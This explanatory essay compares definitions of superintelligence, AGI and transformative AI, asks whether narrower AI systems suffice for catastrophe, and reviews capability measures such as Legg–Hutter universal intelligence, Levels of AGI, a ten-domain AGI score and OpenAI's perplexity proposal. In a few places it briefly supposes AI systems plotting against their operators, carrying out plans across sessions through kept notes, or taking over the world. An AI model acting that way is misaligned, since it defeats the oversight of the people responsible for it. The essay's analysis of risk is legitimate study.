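# Superintelligence and Transformative AI: Definitions, and Whether Narrower Systems Are Enough for Major Risks

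## The terms and the question

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking, and much of the worry about advanced AI is about systems of this kind. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. More capable systems are not always more dangerous. A chess engine that beats every human poses no threat, while a model that does worse than people at many ordinary tasks might still help a small group engineer a virus or shut down a power grid. The question is whether systems well short of superintelligence are enough to cause harm on a grand scale. People who disagree about the answer often use the same terms to mean different things.

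### Basic terms

US federal law currently defines an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). This definition covers spam filters as well as the largest language models. A system is more than its trained model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers deploy a model with standing instructions, tools, ways of acting on its surroundings and sometimes the ability to call other AI systems. A model that is harmless in a chat window can therefore be more dangerous when it has access to a company's network. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal through a series of its own actions, such as running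 code or sending messages, with little human direction between the steps.

A domain is a class of problems, such as chess, protein design or contract law. In *Superintelligent*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky (2016) grades a machine's performance in a domain, from lowest to highest, as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. Strongly superhuman means better than every human by a significant margin. The scale includes "optimal" because performance in some domains has a limit. For example, no intellect can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. Each grade applies to a single domain, so calling a machine "superhuman" means little without naming the domain.

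Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but more specific definitions differ. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who had in mind systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of an operation. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, and the book's definition also required self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition of this kind leaves out autonomous action without stating whether performing well on request is enough. This is a serious gap for questions of risk, since a system that acts unprompted can go wrong in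 different ways from one that only answers when asked. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that approach because the iPhone also generates billions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. As AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* explains, the words "virtually all" exclude a chess engine. In ordinary political use, the term means the step above AGI. In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* described both AGI and superintelligence as theoretical.

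Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes it as a concept similar to superintelligence. The two are only loosely similar, because Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effect and doesn't require any particular ability. One superintelligence might bring about such a transition, but so might a great many ordinary systems used widely in offices and factories.

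In the United States, "super intelligence" now has a second, official meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Roll Call reported that President Trump had complained a week earlier that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The privacy lawyer Dickey (2026) explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order changes the wording of official communications but not statutes, so "super intelligence" currently covers exactly the technologies that federal law already covers as AI. Those technologies include spam filters. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a separate legal definition of the new term. Unless Congress adopts one, a federal document on "SI" and a philosophical paper on superintelligence will usually be about different things.

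### Three senses of "narrower"

Claims that "narrow" AI is safe, or that it is dangerous enough already, can refer to any of three things.

A specialised system is one that engineers build and train for a single class of tasks, and its potential for harm depends on the task. A chess engine, the standard example, represents nothing beyond the board, so making it better at chess would not give it a way to hurt anyone. A protein-design model is just as specialised, but it could design a toxin, since some proteins are toxic.

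An uneven general system is a general-purpose model that is superhuman in some domains and weaker than people in others. Researchers call this pattern "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken those scores.

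A sector system is any AI system, specialised or general, considered as it is used in one sector, such as finance or defence. For example, a bank might use software to approve or refuse loans. The term here describes where people use the system and what they let it decide, which may matter more than how capable it is. A mediocre program that makes the final decision on every mortgage in a country could do more damage than a much more capable one that only gives advice.

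An argument about one of these types of system may not hold for the others. A chess engine cannot plot against its operators because it has no notion that they exist. People often offer this reassurance about narrow AI, but it does not apply to a general-purpose model trained on a vast body of human writing, much of it about people and their plans. A general model with a poor long-term memory might be unable to carry out a plan over several months alone, but a human accomplice could keep notes for it. The loan software could do harm without any plan if it applied a bad rule to enough customers. Evidence of danger may also apply to only one type of system. Evidence that a general model can help with weapons would not show whether trading algorithms are dangerous, and restricting biological design tools would not affect those algorithms.

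Hendrycks and colleagues define some dangerous types of AI purely by what they can do. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure. Either could be a specialised tool or a general model with one dangerous strength. Hendrycks and colleagues say such systems could arrive before or after AGI, but do not argue that either order is more likely. Pandemic AI must produce the pathogen as well as design it, so a model that only made a trained biologist much more effective would not qualify, though it might still be enough for a disaster.

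The strongest AI systems are already exceptional at some tasks. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025. That year they also became able to complete, on their own, some software engineering tasks that would take a human programmer several hours. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a Stanford figure cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). But household robots and models that solve olympiad problems are different systems, so this contrast describes the field more than any single system.

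### Three levels of harm

"Major risk" covers outcomes of very different sizes. Large societal harm, such as a banking crisis, is serious and widespread damage from which a society recovers. A catastrophe, such as a severe pandemic, is mass death or damage on a national or global scale from which humanity can still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It would include a world in which nobody died but people never again decided anything important. A war that killed hundreds of millions might not qualify, because humanity could recover from it.

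Political debate tends to mix all of these together. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, Roll Call reported, Sanders spoke of dangers to the financial system and democratic institutions, and of an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The bill itself covers AI capable of destroying humanity, and evidence that AI endangers the financial system is not evidence that it could do that.

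Whether narrower systems are enough may well depend on the level of harm. McAleese suggests that an AI might need deep, cross-domain understanding before it could be a major source of existential risk. To invent and deploy advanced nanotechnology, for instance, it might have to read scientific papers, plan and run experiments, interpret the results and predict how other actors would respond. The suggestion is tentative and dates from the time of GPT-3, which McAleese judged too weak to pose such a risk. It also assumes that the AI does most of the work itself, but people using several specialised tools might supply the breadth that each tool lacks. Even if McAleese is right, the requirement applies only to existential catastrophe, not to lesser harms such as a bank run. One can consistently believe that narrower systems are enough to cause large societal harm, and perhaps a catastrophe, but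 not to end human control of the future.

Risk estimates often conflate different levels of harm, and sometimes different kinds of AI system. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave, on average, an 18% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would cause an existential catastrophe. In a second survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad outcome". McAleese's summary then lists both figures as estimates of how likely superintelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe. But as McAleese first describes them, the 18% was for a machine weaker than superintelligence, and the 5% was for an extremely bad outcome, which need not be permanent.

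### Enough for disaster, or required for it

A condition is sufficient for a result if the result follows whenever the condition holds, and necessary if the result cannot happen without it. An empty tank is sufficient to stop a car but not necessary, because engine failure can also stop it. Superintelligence could likewise be sufficient for disaster without being necessary. A convincing argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity therefore leaves open whether a weaker system could do so too.

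A useful standard is that a system is sufficient for a given harm if it could cause that harm in the world roughly as it is, with no further advance in AI. Strict sufficiency, which would require the system to make the harm certain, is too strong for this debate, since even pessimists rarely think that a superintelligence would make disaster certain. McAleese put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 50% if one had arrived in 2022, with great uncertainty, and also argued that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one with the goals its makers intended, could remove most other existential risks. Harm from any AI also depends on a malicious user, a careless operator, or a goal that came out wrong in training.

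One credible route to catastrophe through narrower systems is enough to show that superintelligence is not required. Showing that it is required is much harder, because that means ruling out every such route, including those that involve many systems at once. But finding one credible route proves less than people sometimes think, because the route may be very unlikely and most of the danger could still come from superintelligence.

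Forecasts, laws and research budgets all depend on which definition people choose. In the 2014 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. A law that banned only AI superior to humans across domains would not cover narrower systems, so the Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A funder who thinks only superintelligence can do great harm will spend on controlling future systems, while one who thinks narrower systems can do it too has reason to pay for vaccines and network defences as well.

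## Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, part by part

Bostrom's definition has a long ancestry. Its wording changed twice between 1965 and 2014, and each change altered which systems would qualify.

### From Good to Bostrom

The original definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who described an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". "All" includes designing machines, so by definition an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He also suggested that some whales might be ultraintelligent, noting that they have about three times as many neurons as people.

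Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains". It had to be ahead in "practically every field", and Bostrom gave social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity as examples. Good's definition specified a machine, but Bostrom's intellect could be a digital computer, a group of networked computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. "Practically every" is also weaker than Good's "all". A superintelligent machine could be no better than people at designing machines, if that were one of its few weak spots, so an intelligence explosion no longer followed from the definition alone.

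Most people now quote the version in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) cites it from page 22. It covers "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans", as long as the lead extends to "virtually all domains of interest". This version drops the three sample fields. It also replaces "smarter" with "cognitive performance", which is easier to test, and "the best human brains" with "humans", which is harder to pin down. An online guide to the book, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, describes the definition as vague and says clarification will come later.

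### The words of the 2014 definition

"Any intellect" covers more than computers. In a 1998 *FAQ*, Bostrom's candidates included a human brain with extra circuitry. A woman whose implants let her far outthink every specialist alive would be superintelligent, although she would not be an ultraintelligent machine. But Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. So a drug company is not a superintelligence, even if it develops a medicine that no employee could develop alone.

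Bostrom's definition doesn't quantify "greatly exceeds." If a machine beat the best person in every field by only the margin that separates a world chess champion from the runner-up, few people would say it greatly exceeded them. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses separate terms for exceeding humans and greatly exceeding them. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, while AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. How large such a gap looks depends on the scale. A step from 100 to 1,000 becomes a step from 2 to 3 on a scale that counts powers of ten. Chalmers admits that the argument for an intelligence explosion can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it.

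"Cognitive performance" leaves out consciousness and motives. A program that only answered questions, and felt and wanted nothing, would qualify if its answers were far better than any expert's. The definition therefore doesn't imply that a superintelligence is dangerous. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The boundary of "cognitive" is also unclear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel include five-finger grasping among the capacities that require intelligence, so on their view a machine that could prove theorems but struggled to tie shoelaces would have an intellectual weakness as well as a mechanical one.

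"Humans" could mean the average adult, the best expert in each field or all of humanity together. Suppose an AI gives much better tax advice than the average adult but worse advice than a good tax lawyer, and its other skills are at about the same level. It would be superintelligent compared with the average adult, but would fall far short compared with the best experts. Bostrom's 1998 wording suggests the comparison with the best.

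A standard based on all of humanity combined is even harder to meet, because groups can do things that none of their members can. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person working there. In passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom's book describes a growing system that first reaches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and eventually attains "strong superintelligence", far beyond that combined level. The 1998 *FAQ* used "strong superintelligence" differently, to mean an intellect that was better in kind than a human brain, not just faster.

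The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" excludes chess engines. Without it, the website AI Myths points out, even a basic calculator would qualify as superintelligent. But the definition does not specify whose interest counts. Bostrom mentions that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do. People conclude that they far exceed bats by leaving out sonar, which would be near the top of a bat's list. Someone who fears that AI could seize power will care more about strategy, persuasion and hacking than about poetry, and Bostrom's separate list of strategic skills has the same emphasis.

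The answer also depends on how finely one divides the domains. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that cannot accomplish anything. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any grandmaster, rates the position as winning for White until someone plays out the moves. The engine is far ahead of humanity if chess counts as one domain, but behind if blocked positions are a domain of their own. "Virtually all" leaves room for a few gaps like this, but it is unclear how many.

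### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes the simplest, a system that has the abilities of an ordinary human mind but works much faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024) reprints in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of thinking. At a million times normal speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

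To such a mind, the outside world would seem almost frozen. Bostrom writes that if a friend dropped a teacup, a mind running ten thousand times faster than normal could watch it fall for several hours. That figure is a little high, since a cup takes just under half a second to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. The slowness would also be a handicap. A fast mind that needed a bacterial culture to grow for twelve hours would wait more than thirteen years by its own clock. Speed would therefore help most with work that involves little waiting, such as mathematics or programming.

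A quality superintelligence could carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice. A later instalment of the reading guide, *Superintelligence 5*, compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. The 1998 *FAQ* distinguishes quality from speed with the example of a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human's however much it was sped up. Similarly, a typical person with ten thousand years to think might never arrive at general relativity.

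That makes it unclear whether speed alone is enough. Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, the answer depends on what "performance" means. The accelerated brain is far ahead of everyone if performance means the amount of good work done in a year, but it may be no better than its original if performance means the hardest problem a mind can ever solve.

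A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Bostrom thought that each of the three forms could eventually create the others. *Superintelligence 5* summarises this by saying that the forms have the same "indirect reach" but differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks they can do as they are. For example, a mind that is faster than a person's but no deeper might, given enough time, design a deeper one.

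### Whether a team of fast agents would count

Suppose someone ran a large team of AI agents, each about as capable as a person but much faster. Bostrom's definition, as given in Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, would count the team as a collective superintelligence only if its overall performance "vastly outstrips" that of every existing cognitive system, and does so in many very general domains. If existing research communities count as cognitive systems, the team must vastly outperform them as well as every individual.

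A thousand agents, each as good as a capable researcher and fifty times as fast, could do 50,000 researcher-years of work in a year if the work divided perfectly. That is more than a large university does, but far less than the world's millions of researchers do. On the same assumption, a million such agents could do 50 million researcher-years, which is more than all of the world's researchers. One of Bostrom's reasons for excluding companies and the scientific community from his definition is that they can't hold a conversation in real time. That reason wouldn't apply to these agents, because a team that thinks fast enough can do so.

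Work rarely divides perfectly, though. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. One commenter on the guide reports an informal count, based on four lists of notable advances, in which significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000. The commenter blames organisation, saying that scientists cannot read or even notice most of what their colleagues produce. Others reply that earlier scientists took the easy discoveries. One of these commenters, who had worked on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), says each publishable experiment was much harder than the one before.

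AI agents that could share memories and read everything their colleagues wrote might avoid much of the organisational problem, but they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries as everyone else. Copies of one model might also share its blind spots, and so lose some of the benefit that human groups get from varied knowledge and approaches. A big enough and well-organised team could count as a collective superintelligence, but assembling many human-level agents would not be enough alone.

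This affects what counts as evidence about narrower systems. If a team of narrower systems together met Bostrom's bar and then caused a catastrophe, the case would not show that narrower systems are enough. A market crash caused by a thousand trading programs would count as such evidence, because even together, the programs would be useless at medicine, law and almost everything else.

### Stricter and looser versions

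The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, over 50,000 people had signed it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes superintelligence as AI systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, but "significantly" is weaker than "greatly", and "all humans" could mean each person or everyone combined.

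| Version | Better than whom? | By how much? | At what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | Far | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Much | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Chalmers, AI+ | The most intelligent human | Any margin | Intelligence overall |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | As far as that person is beyond a mouse | Intelligence overall |
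| Yudkowsky | Every human | A significant margin, unless performance is already optimal | Every cognitive domain |
| 2025 Statement | All humans | Significantly | Essentially all cognitive tasks |

News coverage can define the term even more loosely. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans". "Vastly" raises the margin by which AI must exceed humans, but the definition omits breadth, the one requirement that clearly rules out a calculator.

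Yudkowsky's version is among the strictest, since it allows no exceptions. An AI far better than everyone at everything except comedy would meet Bostrom's definition but not Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky does not require omniscience, so a superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. But no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, because it would already have accounted for whatever the human had noticed.

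The stricter the definition of superintelligence, the easier it is to show that disaster does not require it. An AI that passed Yudkowsky's test in everything but comedy would be narrower than a superintelligence but about as dangerous. Yudkowsky expects most alignment problems to appear before full superintelligence. The claim that narrower systems are enough is interesting only if it is about systems that fall well short of superintelligence.

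Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are less concerned with exact wording in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they use "intelligence" as a label for the ability to predict and steer the world, whatever processes produce it, and see no need for a precise definition. They argue that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees none, so something real separates the two species, even if scientists cannot yet say exactly what. Similarly, a person caught in a forest fire will burn even if they don't understand the chemistry of combustion. This comparison supports the view that a vague concept can refer to a real danger, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether a particular system falls under a ban.

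### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the assumption, common in this discussion, that AI progresses from narrow skill to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They see no neutral way to list or weigh the many possible goals and environments, so equally plausible models of intelligence could give the same system very different overall scores. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this does not solve the problem, because IQ scores at best correlate with some broader ability in people, and that correlation need not hold for machines.

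They call AI a "strange intelligence" because its abilities are uneven. Their criticism applies most directly to Chalmers's AI++, which is as far above a person as a person is above a mouse, because that comparison requires a single scale. It also applies to Bostrom's account of a system that grows from the human baseline to the combined level of humanity.

Bostrom's definition does not need such a scale, only a comparison between the machine and the best humans in each domain. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien the minds of language models might be, describes approaches that treat an AI as radically non-human and still compare it with people on separate dimensions, such as planning or scientific ability. Suppose a machine scores *m*₁ to *m*ₙ in *n* domains and the best humans score *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. An overall score requires a weight for each domain, and people will disagree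 about the weights. But if every *m* is greater than the corresponding *h*, the machine has the higher total with any positive weights.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that superintelligence makes no sense. It works only if the machine is ahead in every domain, but Bostrom requires only "virtually all". If the machine lost in two domains out of a hundred, anyone who gave those two enough weight could rank the humans higher. So someone has to choose the list of domains and judge that the exceptions are unimportant. "Greatly" also requires a way to measure how far ahead the machine is in each domain, which is easier to find for chess than for wisdom.

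Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as their minds and AI systems have different architectures. They think uneven systems with some superhuman abilities are much more likely than a superintelligence that outdoes people at virtually everything. But a difference in architecture does not show which advantages will last or how much they will matter. If the forecast is right, no AI will ever meet Yudkowsky's definition, and whether one meets Bostrom's will depend on which gaps people are willing to overlook.

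Lasting gaps in an AI's abilities would not necessarily make it safe. Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without assuming general intelligence. His version requires an ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and a second ability that increases along with it. Programming is a plausible candidate for the first, and the second could be the capacity to do science, create weapons or take over the world. Whether those capacities increase with programming ability is an open question, but the argument could apply even to an AI that remained bad at other things, such as comedy.

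## Measuring how broad and how strong a system is

Bostrom's definition has no numbers. A lab that promises to stop short of superintelligence, and anyone who has to check that promise, needs a way to tell how close a system has come. Researchers have tried to build such a measure from pure mathematics, human percentiles and psychological tests. In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a statistic derived from training. None of these measures captures both the "greatly exceeds" and the "virtually all domains" parts of Bostrom's definition well.

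### Universal intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a very general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent acting in an environment, which could be a maze, a board game or a stock market. At each step the agent does something, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward, added up over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

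Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, or strictly its rule for choosing actions, and E is the set of all computable environments. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's score.

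For example, using unrealistically short programs for simplicity, an environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect score in the first environment counts as much as perfect scores in 1,024 environments of the second kind. A chess engine does badly on this measure because it collects almost no reward outside chess. The measure replaces "virtually all domains" with "all computable environments" and "greatly exceeds" with a difference between two numbers.

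Nobody can calculate those numbers exactly. There are infinitely many environments, and no general method finds the shortest program for each. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing which shorter candidates ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this in every case. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close it is. As a practical substitute, they test agents on a random sample of environments.

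The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection matters for risk because two agents could have nearly identical scores even if only one could run a hospital or bring down a national power grid. A program that simulated either environment would be enormous, so both environments would have weights very close to zero.

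### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more practical scheme, *Levels of AGI*, in 2023, and Burnell and colleagues have since built on it. *Levels of AGI* classifies systems on a grid. One axis is performance, measured mostly against adults who have the relevant skill. The other is generality, which is either narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

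| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
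| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

Stockfish is at Level 5, the highest level, but only in the narrow column. Even Level 5 in the general column is easier to reach than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It requires a system to outperform everyone by any margin on most cognitive tasks, while Bostrom requires a great margin in virtually all domains.

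The grid has only two columns, so systems of middling breadth don't fit well in either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. A model that could do office work, but not science or engineering, would fall somewhere in the middle of the five levels.

The grid also rates a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it. Morris and colleagues reasoned that legal or ethical concerns might keep a capable system off the market. That is sensible for measuring ability, but a system's level doesn't show how many decisions people have handed to it.

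### The ten-domain score

Hendrycks and colleagues put a percentage on the distance to AGI. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to organise human mental abilities into a hierarchy and which underlies most modern IQ tests. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived ten domains from the rest:

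- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth ten points, and a score of 100% means the system matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These scores are now old, but *A minimal dynamical model*, a paper from November 2026, still takes its machine scores from the same 2025 table.

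The scale stops at human level. A model that proved theorems beyond any living mathematician would get the same ten points for mathematics as one that matched a good graduate. So the score can show how broad a system's abilities are, up to the standard of an educated adult, but not whether they greatly exceed anyone's. The domains also come from research on people, so the score might miss an important machine ability that no human test was designed to find.

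Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories gets nine points from those two domains, yet Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions is generally intelligent. Many models compensate with a huge context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or by looking up stored notes, which Reynolds regards as faking persistence. This is a fair objection to a definition of intelligence, but it is less reassuring about safety, because an agent that keeps its own notes can still pursue a plan across sessions.

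### How the arithmetic decides who qualifies

Suppose a system scores 90 in eight domains and 20 in the other two, and the pass mark is 70. Whether it passes depends on how one combines the scores.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by ten | 76 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the tenth root | About 67 | No |
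| Harmonic mean | Divide ten by the sum of the reciprocals | About 53 | No |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 20 | No |

With an arithmetic mean, strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean allows much less of this, and a zero in any domain makes the overall score zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its overall score would be zero with a geometric mean instead of 57% with an arithmetic one.

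The choice of mean also affects what a developer has reason to work on. If the system in the example improved from 20 to 40 in one weak domain, its arithmetic mean would rise by only two points, to 78, but its geometric mean would rise by almost five, to about 71, which is enough to pass. Improving from 90 to 100 in a strong domain would add one point to the arithmetic mean and less than one to the geometric mean.

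*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) avoids choosing a single rule. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(*p*) = ((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The generalised mean equals the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero, and the minimum as *p* falls without limit. The paper plots a system's score against *p* and measures the area under the curve, which gives an uneven system a lower score. Someone has to choose the range of *p*. The argument for penalising unevenness is that a person with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually has trouble functioning. This argument may apply less well to machines, which can often hand a task they are bad at to another program or to a person.

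Bostrom's "virtually all" is closer to a count of strong domains than to any of these averages. The system in the example is strong in eight of ten domains, which few people would call virtually all.

Which domains are weak matters more for judging danger, but all four rules give the same score wherever the two low scores fall. If they were for hearing and visual processing, the system might be about as dangerous as one that scored 90 throughout. If they were for reasoning and long-term memory, it might be unable to carry out any long plan without help.

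### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki reasoned that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence.

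A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also known as the loss, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

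Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.39, which corresponds to a perplexity of 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely options. A model that predicted the passage better, giving each correct token a probability of 1/2, would have a lower log-perplexity of 0.69 and a lower perplexity of 2.

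OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scored 0.761. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 40% to about 47%. An unreleased model reached 0.732. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is about 2, but admits not knowing what they will be.

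Models may soon reach that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If the faster rate held, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in under three months. But the speed-up might not be entirely real. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the trend.

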